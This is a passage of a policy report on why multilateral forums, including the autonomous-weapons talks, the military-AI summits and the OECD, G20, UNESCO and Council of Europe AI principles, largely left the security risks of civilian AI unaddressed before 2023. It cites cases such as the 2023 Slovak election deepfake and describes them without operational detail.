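# Why multilateral forums left civilian AI risks to peace and security largely unaddressed before 2023, and how states began to act

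## What the gap was and which risks fell into it

Civilian artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that companies, universities and others research, develop or deploy for non-military purposes, regardless of how anyone uses it later. Examples include chatbots and the software that lets a photographer's drone follow a moving car. Such systems can still affect international peace and security, the United Nations Charter's phrase for preventing and ending armed conflict and serious threats between or across states. Criminals have used chatbots to run ransomware attacks, and armies fly modified commercial drones in Ukraine.

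Before 2023, governments discussed AI in two separate sets of international meetings. Meetings on weapons covered military AI, meaning AI that armed forces develop or adopt for weapons or for tasks such as planning and intelligence. Meetings on ethics and the economy covered civilian AI but not security. The risk of a civilian chatbot helping somebody build a weapon could therefore go undiscussed in both.

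In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) wrote that until recently the risks "were largely falling into a governance gap", because talks on civilian AI and talks on military AI had both failed to address them properly. A governance gap is a risk that no multilateral forum has both the mandate and the practice of dealing with. A multilateral forum is a standing or recurring meeting in which several states discuss or agree rules. In their account, states began to act because the technology moved fast and because they recognised a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting alone although all would do better if all held back.

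Before 2023, diplomats had spent a decade considering AI and security almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to Boulanin in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*. SIPRI's Yearbook 2024 dates the change to 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI and two new series of summits began, one on military AI and one on the safety of the most advanced civilian systems.

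Vincent Boulanin wrote or co-wrote both texts, so the Yearbook is not independent confirmation. Charles Ovink works for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which ran the project behind the 2025 report jointly with SIPRI. The EU-funded project aimed to promote responsible innovation, the practices by which developers identify, assess and reduce the harms their work could cause. These ties don't make the claim wrong, but its examples offer little support for the period before 2023. The 2025 report's introduction names three processes that excluded the security risks of civilian AI, and only the autonomous weapons talks began before that year. The summits on military AI began in February 2023, and the UN's Global Digital Compact dates from 2024.

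### Two meanings of dual-use

Many of these risks arise because AI is dual-use, a term with two meanings. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms control and export control specialists still use it narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, it covers anything that has a beneficial purpose but could also be used for harm, including cyberattacks and political influence operations.

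How officials define "dual-use" affects which risks they consider their responsibility. A commercial drone with explosives attached is dual-use in both the narrow and the wide sense. A faked recording of a politician is dual-use only in the wide sense, because it need not involve any military, so an official using the narrow sense could reasonably leave it to someone else.

Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people can turn almost anything to violence. The Toyota pick-up, for example, was the Islamic State's favourite vehicle around 2015, but this did not lead to calls for a treaty on pick-ups. They respond that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets one attacker operate on a much larger scale, and may make new kinds of harm possible.

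### Misuse, accidents and structural effects

The SIPRI report sorts the risks by how the harm comes about, using a distinction from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse risk is the risk of harm from somebody deliberately using a system in a way its makers did not intend and would object to.

Accidental risk is the risk of unintended harm from a system's use, whether the system fails or works as designed. For instance, chatbots' errors pile up online until citizens find it hard to tell what is true. If a cyberattack then paralysed part of the economy, the government would struggle to calm demands for retaliation against whichever state the public blamed, because few people would believe what it said.

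Structural risk comes from AI's wider effects on society and on relations between states. If advanced AI sped up science in the few countries that had it, those countries would probably use the advantage to modernise their arsenals, and their rivals would respond. This could happen without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary of the 2019 article, lists the destabilisation of nuclear deterrence as a risk that is neither misuse nor accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that the boundaries between the categories are loose. For example, faking a single recording is misuse, but the slow loss of trust in all recordings looks more structural.

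The best-known case of misuse in politics is a recording of that sort. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. The conversation never took place. The clip was a deepfake, with both voices generated by AI. *Fake Voices of Europe*, a reconstruction by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper taz, traces how the clip spread that day. The clip's metadata give a creation time of 10.04 a.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted it on the messaging service Telegram at 12.05, and a former member of parliament put it on Facebook at 3.05 p.m. Tódová's newspaper called it a hoax less than an hour later. By then Slovakia's pre-election silence, which bars the media from covering the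 campaign, had begun.

A fact-checker quoted in the Central European Digital Media Observatory's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* estimated that at least 100,000 people saw the clip on Facebook. Šimečka's party led in the exit polls but lost, with just under 18 per cent of the vote against almost 23 per cent for Robert Fico's party. The case matters for international security because Fico had promised to end military aid to neighbouring Ukraine, so a fake that helped him would have affected the war there.

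It is still disputed whether the clip helped him. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that it played a key role in getting disenchanted voters to the polls, but calls the analysis speculative because data are lacking. Progressive Slovakia, the party the clip targeted, is not convinced. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, its vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, said the party's own analysis suggested that it did better than its rival at winning over undecided voters in the last days.

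In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) offer a more mundane explanation for the gap between the exit polls and the result: distrustful Fico supporters tended not to talk to pollsters. They add that only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote and that more than half already believed stories about election rigging, so the clip fitted what those people already believed. Even so, they do not dismiss the clip, because prominent politicians shared it and nobody can measure how far it spread through private messaging. The whole argument lacks evidence of how people who heard the clip then voted.

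Its origin is just as unclear. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Washington of meddling in the election that same morning. IPI sees the incident as a pro-Russian operation to help Fico, but Boulanin and colleagues say that nobody has firmly established direct Russian involvement. Slovak police closed the case in October 2024 because they could not trace the culprit, but a prosecutor ordered them to reopen it.

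Other elections suggest that a fake needs good timing and enough realism to matter much. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the synthetic images it identified came from obscure accounts and reached few people, though the most realistic fabrications drew more engagement than most political ones. When SIPRI and the UN disarmament office asked a group of experts to rate their concern from 0 to 5, 14 of the 15 who answered on political misuse gave it a 5. It was the kind of misuse that alarmed them most, though nobody has shown an effect in its most famous case.

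### What researchers warned of in 2018

The Slovak clip dates from September 2023, so it cannot show what states overlooked before that year. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is better evidence. The report, by 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI, grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, or by early 2023.

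A phishing message tailored to one victim works better than bulk mail, but it takes skilled labour to research the victim and write the text. If AI does that work, an attacker can send tailored messages in bulk. AI software also spreads quickly once researchers publish it, and it lets attackers stay anonymous and at a distance from the people they hurt. Because of properties like these, Brundage and colleagues expected familiar threats to grow, new ones to appear, and attacks to become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

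*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described fabricated videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, and said there was no obvious reason why imitated voices could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings. It also described terrorists using commercial drones and autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives, and criminals using AI to estimate how much a victim could pay and to handle conversations with people whose files they had locked.

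Such misuse is now documented. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that criminals had let Claude choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, found AI videos with invented political statements circulating freely on platforms in Hungary.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, only of experiments by security researchers, so a diplomat could fairly have called the danger hypothetical. They also left out accidents and structural risks, including a race between competitors to cut corners on safety, which they considered urgent but outside their scope. They addressed their four main recommendations to policymakers, researchers and engineers in general terms, and none was for states to take the matter to an international forum. Specialists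 had warned of misuse in print, but a government would have had to raise the warning where states negotiate.

### What a forum can take up

Whether a government could address these risks in a forum depended partly on the forum's mandate, the text that defines what it may discuss and produce. Civilian and military mandates can both exclude the same risk. Negotiators of the Global Digital Compact largely left out the question of how people might weaponise civilian AI, because military uses were outside the Compact's scope. A group with a mandate for autonomous weapons has reason to leave out the same question, because civilian systems such as chatbots are not weapons.

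Only parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, can take part in its decisions, while every UN member sits in the General Assembly. Neither body has companies as members, which makes civilian AI harder to address because companies build the most capable systems.

Another obstacle is the weapons convention's consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a decision. The General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. Consensus is required for the mandate as well as the final result. In May 2023 the convention's expert group could not agree on its next mandate, and in November the parties settled on wording that left open what kind of instrument the group was working towards. A single state can therefore keep a new subject out of the discussions by refusing to widen the mandate.

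A risk may also have gone unaddressed because nobody raised it, even though a forum's mandate was wide enough to cover it and no state objected. In that case, the cause would be a lack of interest rather than the forum's rules.

### Mentioned, discussed, acted on

"Not properly addressed" is a vague standard, and a single sentence in a communiqué could count for or against it. Three levels of treatment make it easier to compare forums:

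- A forum mentioned a risk if one of its documents, or a delegate speaking on the record, named it.
- It discussed the risk if states gave it time as a subject of its own, for example in an agenda item, an expert meeting or an exchange of working papers.
- It acted on the risk if it produced something aimed at it, such as a rule, a recommendation, or a duty to test or report.

This report assesses how forums treated the security risk, rather than AI in general. A declaration that AI should be safe and trustworthy counts as action on AI, but as at most a mention of the risk that someone could use a civilian model to attack another state.

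Mentions of a risk before 2023 do little to weaken SIPRI's claim, because the gap concerns what states did in practice, and states mention many things. Sustained discussion in a forum with a suitable mandate would weaken the claim, and action on a risk would refute it for that risk. Because SIPRI wrote "largely", one case of action would not refute the broader claim, but several cases across different kinds of risk would.

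Rules that never mention AI could also count against the claim. A treaty that bans a weapon regardless of how it is made already covers one designed with AI, though it is unclear whether the treaty's members noticed the new tool and adjusted their checks. Boulanin and colleagues themselves report that members of the chemical and biological weapons treaties have begun expert talks, with industry present, on how people could misuse AI to develop such weapons. If those talks started before 2023, they are evidence against the claim.

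The gap may have lasted beyond 2023. The same SIPRI report that describes states as having begun to act also says that within the UN system the issue "still falls between institutional chairs". If that was true in November 2025, then 2023 was only when states started talking about the problem.

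## The talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened for signature in 1981, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its members regulate each type of weapon in a separate protocol. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before armies used them in battle, so the convention seemed a natural place to discuss another weapon that hardly existed yet. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, called for a moratorium on robots that could kill without human intervention, and that November the convention's members agreed to hold informal talks.

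The informal meetings ran from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the convention's members set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in Geneva in November 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the talks became the focal point for governments' discussions of the military uses of AI. The convention took on that role because it held regular meetings on the subject when no other forum did, though no rule assigned it the role.

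Even progress in civilian AI served as a reason to talk about weapons. Shortly before the group's first meeting, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that rapid advances in "the civilian and military application of artificial intelligence" should spur the talks on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots quoted the remark in *Outreach at the UN in New York*.

### What the mandate covered

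The group's first mandate was to examine new technologies connected with lethal autonomous weapon systems and to agree on "possible recommendations" about how to deal with them. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that states deliberately left the mandate broad because, after three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was and what kind of policy it needed. Boulanin later argued that talks on military AI had failed to deal with the risks of civilian AI, yet his description of the mandate as broad gives reason to doubt that it was simply too narrow.

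The group could recommend a treaty, a declaration or nothing at all, but its subject was limited in two ways. The technology had to relate to autonomous weapons, and the group had to consider it in the context of the convention's aim of limiting suffering in armed conflict. A chatbot that helps criminals extort money from a hospital is outside both limits, and so is a faked recording released before an election. A commercial drone that an armed group fits with target-recognition software might be inside both, because it becomes an autonomous weapon and the armed group may be fighting a war.

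States argued at length about the scope of the talks, but the dispute was over which weapons to include. In 2018 Russia wanted the group to consider future weapons with an "advanced" level of AI and exclude existing ones. A year later India suggested that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, should be a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive.

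One of the five agenda items in 2019 was a review of "potential military applications of related technologies". Much of that technology was civilian as well as military, so this item was the most likely place to discuss civilian AI. Under it, delegations mostly discussed how armed forces might adopt autonomy and whether autonomy would make those forces more or less likely to obey the law.

The consensus rule affected the wording of texts as well as the choice of subject. The 2019 report dropped "human control" as a term in its own right, although most states used the phrase, because the United States insisted. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, a commentary for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2019) reported that the final meeting ran until 3.08 in the morning and still produced a disappointing report.

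### The eleven guiding principles

The group's main product before 2023 was a set of guiding principles. States agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 they dropped the word "possible" and added principle (c), and the convention's members adopted all eleven that November. In brief:

- (a) International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to all weapon systems.
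- (b) Humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. How much interaction this takes depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.
- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using emerging weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command.
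- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
- (f) When developing or acquiring such weapons, states should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking, the risk that terrorist groups will acquire them and the risk of proliferation.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon.
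- (h) States should consider how the technologies might help them comply with international humanitarian law.
- (i) Policy measures should not treat the technologies as if they were human.
- (j) Discussions and measures under the convention should not hold back the peaceful use of "intelligent autonomous technologies", whether by slowing their progress or by limiting access to them.
- (k) The convention "offers an appropriate framework" for dealing with the issue.

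None of these is binding, and the group affirmed them without prejudging the outcome of later discussions. Most concern how states should develop, review and command weapons, and only (j) refers to civilian technology.

Principle (f) comes close, since it names terrorist groups. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), the British campaign group Article 36 read it as a general requirement for states to manage access to their weapons, which could apply to any kind of weapon. The principle applies when somebody develops or acquires a weapon system, and in practice it guides states. It does little to stop an armed group that buys a commercial drone, adds civilian software and builds the weapon itself.

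### Who wanted to protect peaceful uses

Principle (j) goes back to the group's first meeting. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* shows that the group had already concluded in its 2017 report that its work should not hamper civilian research, development and use, or access to them, because the technology had both civilian and military uses. States therefore agreed from the start to protect civilian AI from the weapons talks, in the same report that affirmed that humanitarian law applies to all weapons.

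Russia argued openly for this protection. In a 2017 statement quoted by the military news site SOFREP, it called the difficulty of separating civilian from military development "an essential obstacle" in the talks. It also said it was "hardly acceptable" for the talks to restrict people's freedom to benefit from autonomous technologies. TechSpot's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots* reports that the same statement rejected preventive bans on the weapons themselves. Concern for civilian research therefore also supported Russia's position on weapons.

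Article 36 attributes the worry to "some delegations" and doubts that all of them meant it. It finds the worry about progress implausible, because the ban on blinding lasers had no effect on civilian technology and representatives of the technology sector had not raised the concern. It finds the worry about access more reasonable, because governments might label a technology dual-use and then make political decisions about which countries could have it. Countries that import their technology have the most to lose from such decisions, so support for the principle probably went well beyond Russia. The principle also needed consensus, so states that favoured a weapons treaty accepted it too.

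Supporters of a treaty had their own reason to keep civilian AI out of it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for a ban, told the 2017 meeting that prohibiting autonomous weapons would clearly not hold back socially useful innovation. It stressed that it wanted to ban only these weapons, not autonomous robots in general, civilian or military (ICRAC, 2017). To win over hesitant governments, campaigners had to promise that a treaty would leave civilian technology alone, and warnings about the dangers of civilian AI would have weakened that promise.

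The group's mandate excluded most civilian AI from the talks. Principle (j) added a presumption that, when civilian technology did come up, the group should protect it. Read literally, the principle did not bar the subject, since a working paper on how armed groups misuse commercial software would not have hampered anyone's peaceful use of it. But the principle covers "discussions" as well as measures, although Article 36 considered the idea that mere discussion could slow technology "wildly out of step with reality". A reluctant state could therefore have cited the principle as soon as a debate turned to controls on civilian products.

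### Warnings about proliferation and dual use

Delegates did raise some related dangers before 2023. ICT4Peace (2025), a Swiss foundation, reports that many participants at the 2017 meeting were concerned about the proliferation and security of autonomous weapons, and that some feared an arms race. Two years later, in the UN's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), the group's chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, recorded similar concerns about an arms race and unconstrained proliferation, including to non-state actors. Delegations had also noted that the underlying technology was dual-use, which the chair recorded in a single sentence together with the importance of "taking care not to hinder civilian development and applications".

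The group included the concern about terrorists and proliferation in principle (f), which asks states to consider the matter. It included the remark about dual use in principle (j), as a reason for restraint. The group therefore mentioned the dual-use character of AI but did not discuss it or act on it. It went somewhat further on armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons, since a principle is a kind of recommendation, but that principle concerns weapons rather than civilian AI.

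The options for future work that Gjorgjinski listed, all of which concerned weapons, are better evidence of what states wanted. Some delegations called for a binding treaty, others called for a political declaration, and some held that existing law was enough. Other proposals included better legal reviews of weapons, a compilation of existing law and good practice, and expert groups to share advice on responsible use.

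Any state could have blocked a mandate to study the misuse of civilian AI, but there is little sign that anyone asked for one, so the veto doesn't explain much here. Delegates had at least one opportunity to raise other matters, because the timetable for the March 2023 session, which Boulanin reproduces, ended with "any other subjects raised by delegations". They spent the week on their usual disputes, such as whether they needed a definition before negotiating and whether the result should be binding.

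Boulanin also suggests that proliferation never became a major theme because it was one of the problems that did not fit squarely into the convention's mandate. He saw more room to discuss it in the UN General Assembly, where states opened a second set of talks on autonomous weapons in November 2023.

### Whether the narrow subject was worth the cost

The group arguably needed a narrow subject to make progress. Gjorgjinski credited its reliance on international humanitarian law with "enabling a precise normative discussion". Governments already accepted this law, and their lawyers and officers knew how to apply it to a new weapon. No comparable rules existed for a chatbot that might help a criminal in one country attack a company in another. The group also had little time. It met for ten days in 2019, three of them informal, and in 2023 its members gave it 20 days of meetings for the next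 two years.

At the 2023 session, states struggled to agree even on a narrow subject. The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, proposed ruling out weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and control as the law requires. Some states wanted more detail. The United States objected to the additions, and Russia proposed deleting the sentence. The group settled on a statement that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which Boulanin calls "rather tautological". Damico also wanted systems to be reliable, explainable and traceable. The United States and Britain had adopted similar principles at home, but opposed them in Geneva because they had no basis in humanitarian law. Rules for civilian companies would probably have fared worse, since governments would not accept even their own principles for weapons in an international text.

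However, the narrow focus on autonomous weapons may have crowded out other subjects during the decade when diplomats concerned with AI and security discussed little else. A foreign ministry has only a few people who follow AI and security, and for years they met at the Geneva talks. Having one forum also gave states a reason not to open another. When the Security Council first took up AI in 2023, Russia objected that the convention was the right place to discuss military uses of AI.

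Both arguments are overstated. Ten years of narrowly focused talks produced no treaty or even a shared definition, although by 2023 most states favoured a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The talks took up only ten days a year, so governments could still discuss civilian AI elsewhere. If the convention crowded out other risks, it did so by leading diplomats to associate "AI and security" with weapons. That is plausible, but hard to separate from the simpler explanation that few governments regarded civilian AI as a security problem before chatbots reached millions of people in late 2022.

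### The summits on military AI

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) showed that states could broaden the discussion without asking the convention's members for approval. It grew out of the Dutch parliament's 2021 decision that the Netherlands should lead in setting norms for military AI. The Dutch and South Korean governments held it in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. They chose to cover every military use of AI, including command and control, logistics, personnel management, and search and rescue, rather than replicate the Geneva talks.

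About 2,500 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society, compared with around 200 at a typical meeting of the Geneva group. Eighty governments sent representatives. The hosts' "call to action" proposed a global commission to clarify what military AI is and how states could develop and use it responsibly. Several observers thought the text went no further than the eleven principles of 2019, and some complained that it avoided autonomous weapons.

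Boulanin reports that 57 out of 80 governments endorsed it, while early news reports put the number above 60. Governments were less enthusiastic than either figure suggests, because the hosts listed each one as an endorser unless it opted out, and circulated the final text too late for some delegations to study it properly. India, Brazil and South Africa opted out. China and the United States were both among the endorsers.

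At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the more than 90 governments present endorsed a "blueprint for action". China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and this time neither the United States nor China did. Attendance was similar at both summits, but the share of governments endorsing the text fell from about two-thirds to about four in ten, even though neither text was binding.

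The United States had presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the first summit. It is not legally binding, and it covers both weapons and systems that help commanders make decisions. States that endorse it commit, among other things, to review the legality of their military AI, test it throughout its life and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. All of these commitments concern what a state's own armed forces do. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

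The summits limited their scope in the same way. They cover an army's use of a commercial language model to sort intelligence reports, but generally not the use of the same model by a criminal or a foreign intelligence service to attack a power company. The Seoul blueprint, a 2024 document about armed forces, contains one exception. It briefly calls for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups, which would cover the misuse of a civilian model.

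The summits left out civilian AI because their organisers set out to fill a gap in the discussion of military AI. The Dutch parliament had asked for that focus, and the organisers wanted to supplement the talks on autonomous weapons. Neither of the obstacles in Geneva explains the omission, because the summits had no treaty mandate to respect, no single state could veto their texts, and companies attended.

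### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention's expert group had until the Seventh Review Conference to finish its work under the 2023 mandate. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomat called the mandate's open wording "a carefully crafted formula". The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Diplomats told Reuters that they had spent hours that night on a few words (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

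The members gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100 countries. Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but its figure includes states that were merely open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia maintained that existing law was enough, and Israel also opposed binding rules. Because the 128 parties decide by consensus, the majority could not outvote these states.

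Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the convention. Civilian AI played no part in this dispute, and the new mandate commits the group to work on autonomous weapons until the end of 2028.

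## The AI principles of the OECD, the G20, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

While diplomats in Geneva argued about weapons, other parts of the same governments wrote principles for AI in general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first set in May 2019. A month later the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began work in 2019 on what became a treaty in 2024.

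If states addressed the security risks of civilian AI before 2023, these texts are a likely place to find evidence of it. A text can leave out a risk by not mentioning it, by covering it only with general words about safety, or by expressly placing it outside the text's scope.

### Misuse in the OECD and G20 principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI, and five recommendations for governments. It is not legally binding. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work properly under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse" and "not pose unreasonable safety risk". Developers and operators should also manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks to privacy and digital security.

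The OECD AI Principles do not mention weapons, armed forces or peace, but they do not exclude military uses either. They define an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which covers systems that select military targets as well as those that recommend products on a shopping site. Military AI was therefore formally within the principles, although the OECD's members gave no sign of having it in mind.

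A year later the OECD explained what it meant by misuse in *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), a report for the G20's digital economy task force. It said developers can protect against foreseeable misuse and against the use of systems "for purposes other than those for which they were originally designed". That would cover a commercial drone turned into a weapon. The OECD's own examples, such as hackers taking control of a driverless car or a household appliance, were closer to product safety. It also noted that existing laws, for instance on consumer protection, already defined unreasonable safety risks.

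In those examples the attacker breaks into an AI system, but many of the cases that worry security specialists involve an attacker who simply uses one. A chatbot can write a convincing extortion letter without malfunctioning or being hacked. The 2019 principle can cover this case too, but a company that relied on the OECD's explanation would probably have checked first whether its product could fail or be hacked.

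The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. In their joint statement, the G20 (2019) called its AI principles non-binding and listed security among the "societal challenges" of AI, along with privacy, labour market changes and new digital divides. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but, more cautiously, only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, one of which concerns international co-operation.

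In the same statement, the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to fighting the use of the internet for "violent extremist and terrorist purposes" and encouraged the digital industry to help. The issue was fresh because a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, had livestreamed his attack on two mosques three months earlier. The ministers made no such commitment on AI. Economic ministers could evidently discuss the misuse of a civilian technology for violence once they saw it as a problem.

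### Peace and malicious use in UNESCO's text

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is much longer than the OECD's text and comes closer to the subject of security. UNESCO's 193 members agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis". The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time.

UNESCO's constitution commits it to contributing to peace and security through education, science and culture, as the Recommendation's preamble recalls. The members accordingly gave the Recommendation the aim of "stimulating the peaceful use of AI systems" and made life in peaceful societies one of its basic values. They wrote that AI should not "divide and turn individuals and groups against each other", which political disinformation can do. They also listed "dual use" among the ethical issues that AI raises, but did not explain the term.

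The principles came closest to addressing weapons in a sentence on human responsibility: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Campaigners against autonomous weapons could cite it, but it applies equally to hospital software that decides which patient gets treatment first.

UNESCO's members defined security risks narrowly, as "vulnerabilities to attack", and safety risks as unwanted harms. Under these definitions, the security risk of a chatbot is that somebody might attack it. The risk that somebody might use it to attack others would have to count as a safety risk, along with every other unwanted harm.

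In one passage, UNESCO's members went further and said that states should work with researchers and others to "investigate, prevent and mitigate any potentially malicious uses of AI systems". All 193 states adopted this recommendation a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it is the best evidence in these texts against the claim that civilian forums ignored the problem. A UNESCO flyer gives two examples of malicious intent, spreading disinformation and hijacking "core processes", so the organisation had more in mind than biased software.

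However, the recommendation is one clause at the end of a paragraph about investigating harm and compensating for it. It does not distinguish between fraud and planning a massacre, and it does not address relations between states. It therefore counts as action on misuse in general, but only as a mention of the risk to international peace and security. In another passage, which could have had more practical effect, UNESCO's members recommended that governments and multilateral organisations lead on the safety and security of AI and develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety". Such standards could include tests of whether a model helps an attacker, though the members did not ask for those specifically.

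### The Council of Europe and national defence

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in May 1949, a month after the signing of the NATO treaty. Two of them, Ireland and Sweden, belonged to no military alliance. Article 1 of the Statute excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the organisation's scope, so its members could not have used it to regulate military AI even if they had all wanted to.

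In September 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set up a group of experts to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The group was to base its work on the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It completed a feasibility study in December 2020. A second committee then negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the ministers adopted in May 2024. The negotiators took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, according to the OECD's (2024) review of its own principles.

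The convention excludes national defence entirely, in almost the same words as the Statute. Its exemption for national security is optional. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. The convention also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

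### Why a military exclusion does not cover misuse

Suppose a company sells software that imitates voices. An army might use it to deceive enemy commanders, an intelligence service to discredit a foreign politician, and a party activist to discredit a rival at home. The defence exclusion removes the army's use from the convention, and the national security clause lets a state leave out what its own intelligence service does, but neither provision affects the activist's use.

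Neither provision makes the company's own work a military matter, because the company designs and sells a civilian product in all three cases. States could require it to block imitations of politicians or check who its customers are, which would make misuse harder without regulating any army. A military exclusion therefore applies to certain users and purposes, and states remain free to make rules for everyone else who builds, sells or abuses the same system.

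The boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear when armed forces buy the same general-purpose models as everybody else, meaning models that can perform many tasks. A government might then resist controls on the civilian product because they would affect what its army could buy. That would justify negotiating particular rules carefully, but not leaving out misuse by criminals and terrorists.

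The Council of Europe's history supports this reading. Under the same Statute, its members concluded a convention on cybercrime in 2001, which obliges states to make it a crime to break into computer systems, and another on preventing terrorism in 2005. They did not regard either subject as national defence.

The AI convention also addresses misuse. In the preamble, the states express concern about it and oppose the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. Article 5 requires parties to take measures that seek to prevent AI systems from being used to undermine democratic institutions and processes. If such a treaty had bound Slovakia in 2023, it would clearly have been relevant to the faked recording of Šimečka.

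The convention's negotiators kept an article on misuse of AI that damages democracy, but they included none on people who use AI to build a weapon or disable another country's power grid. The convention's general duty to assess risks to human rights could cover such misuse, since it threatens the right to life, although each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with them.

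It is harder to show that forums dropped military use and misuse together before 2023. The clearest example, the UN's Global Digital Compact, is from 2024, as is the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems. The OECD, G20 and UNESCO principles cover misuse only briefly and in general terms, and a military exclusion cannot explain this because none of them contains an express one.

The way people categorised AI may explain more. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how scholars have mapped the many international initiatives on AI. In one of these maps, Tallberg and colleagues (2023) sort the initiatives by subject into "security-military" and "non-military". Civilian AI that threatens security fits neither category well. If officials divided the subject in the same way, those working on non-military AI could have assumed that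 someone else was responsible for security.

### Competence, ministries and the wish for agreement

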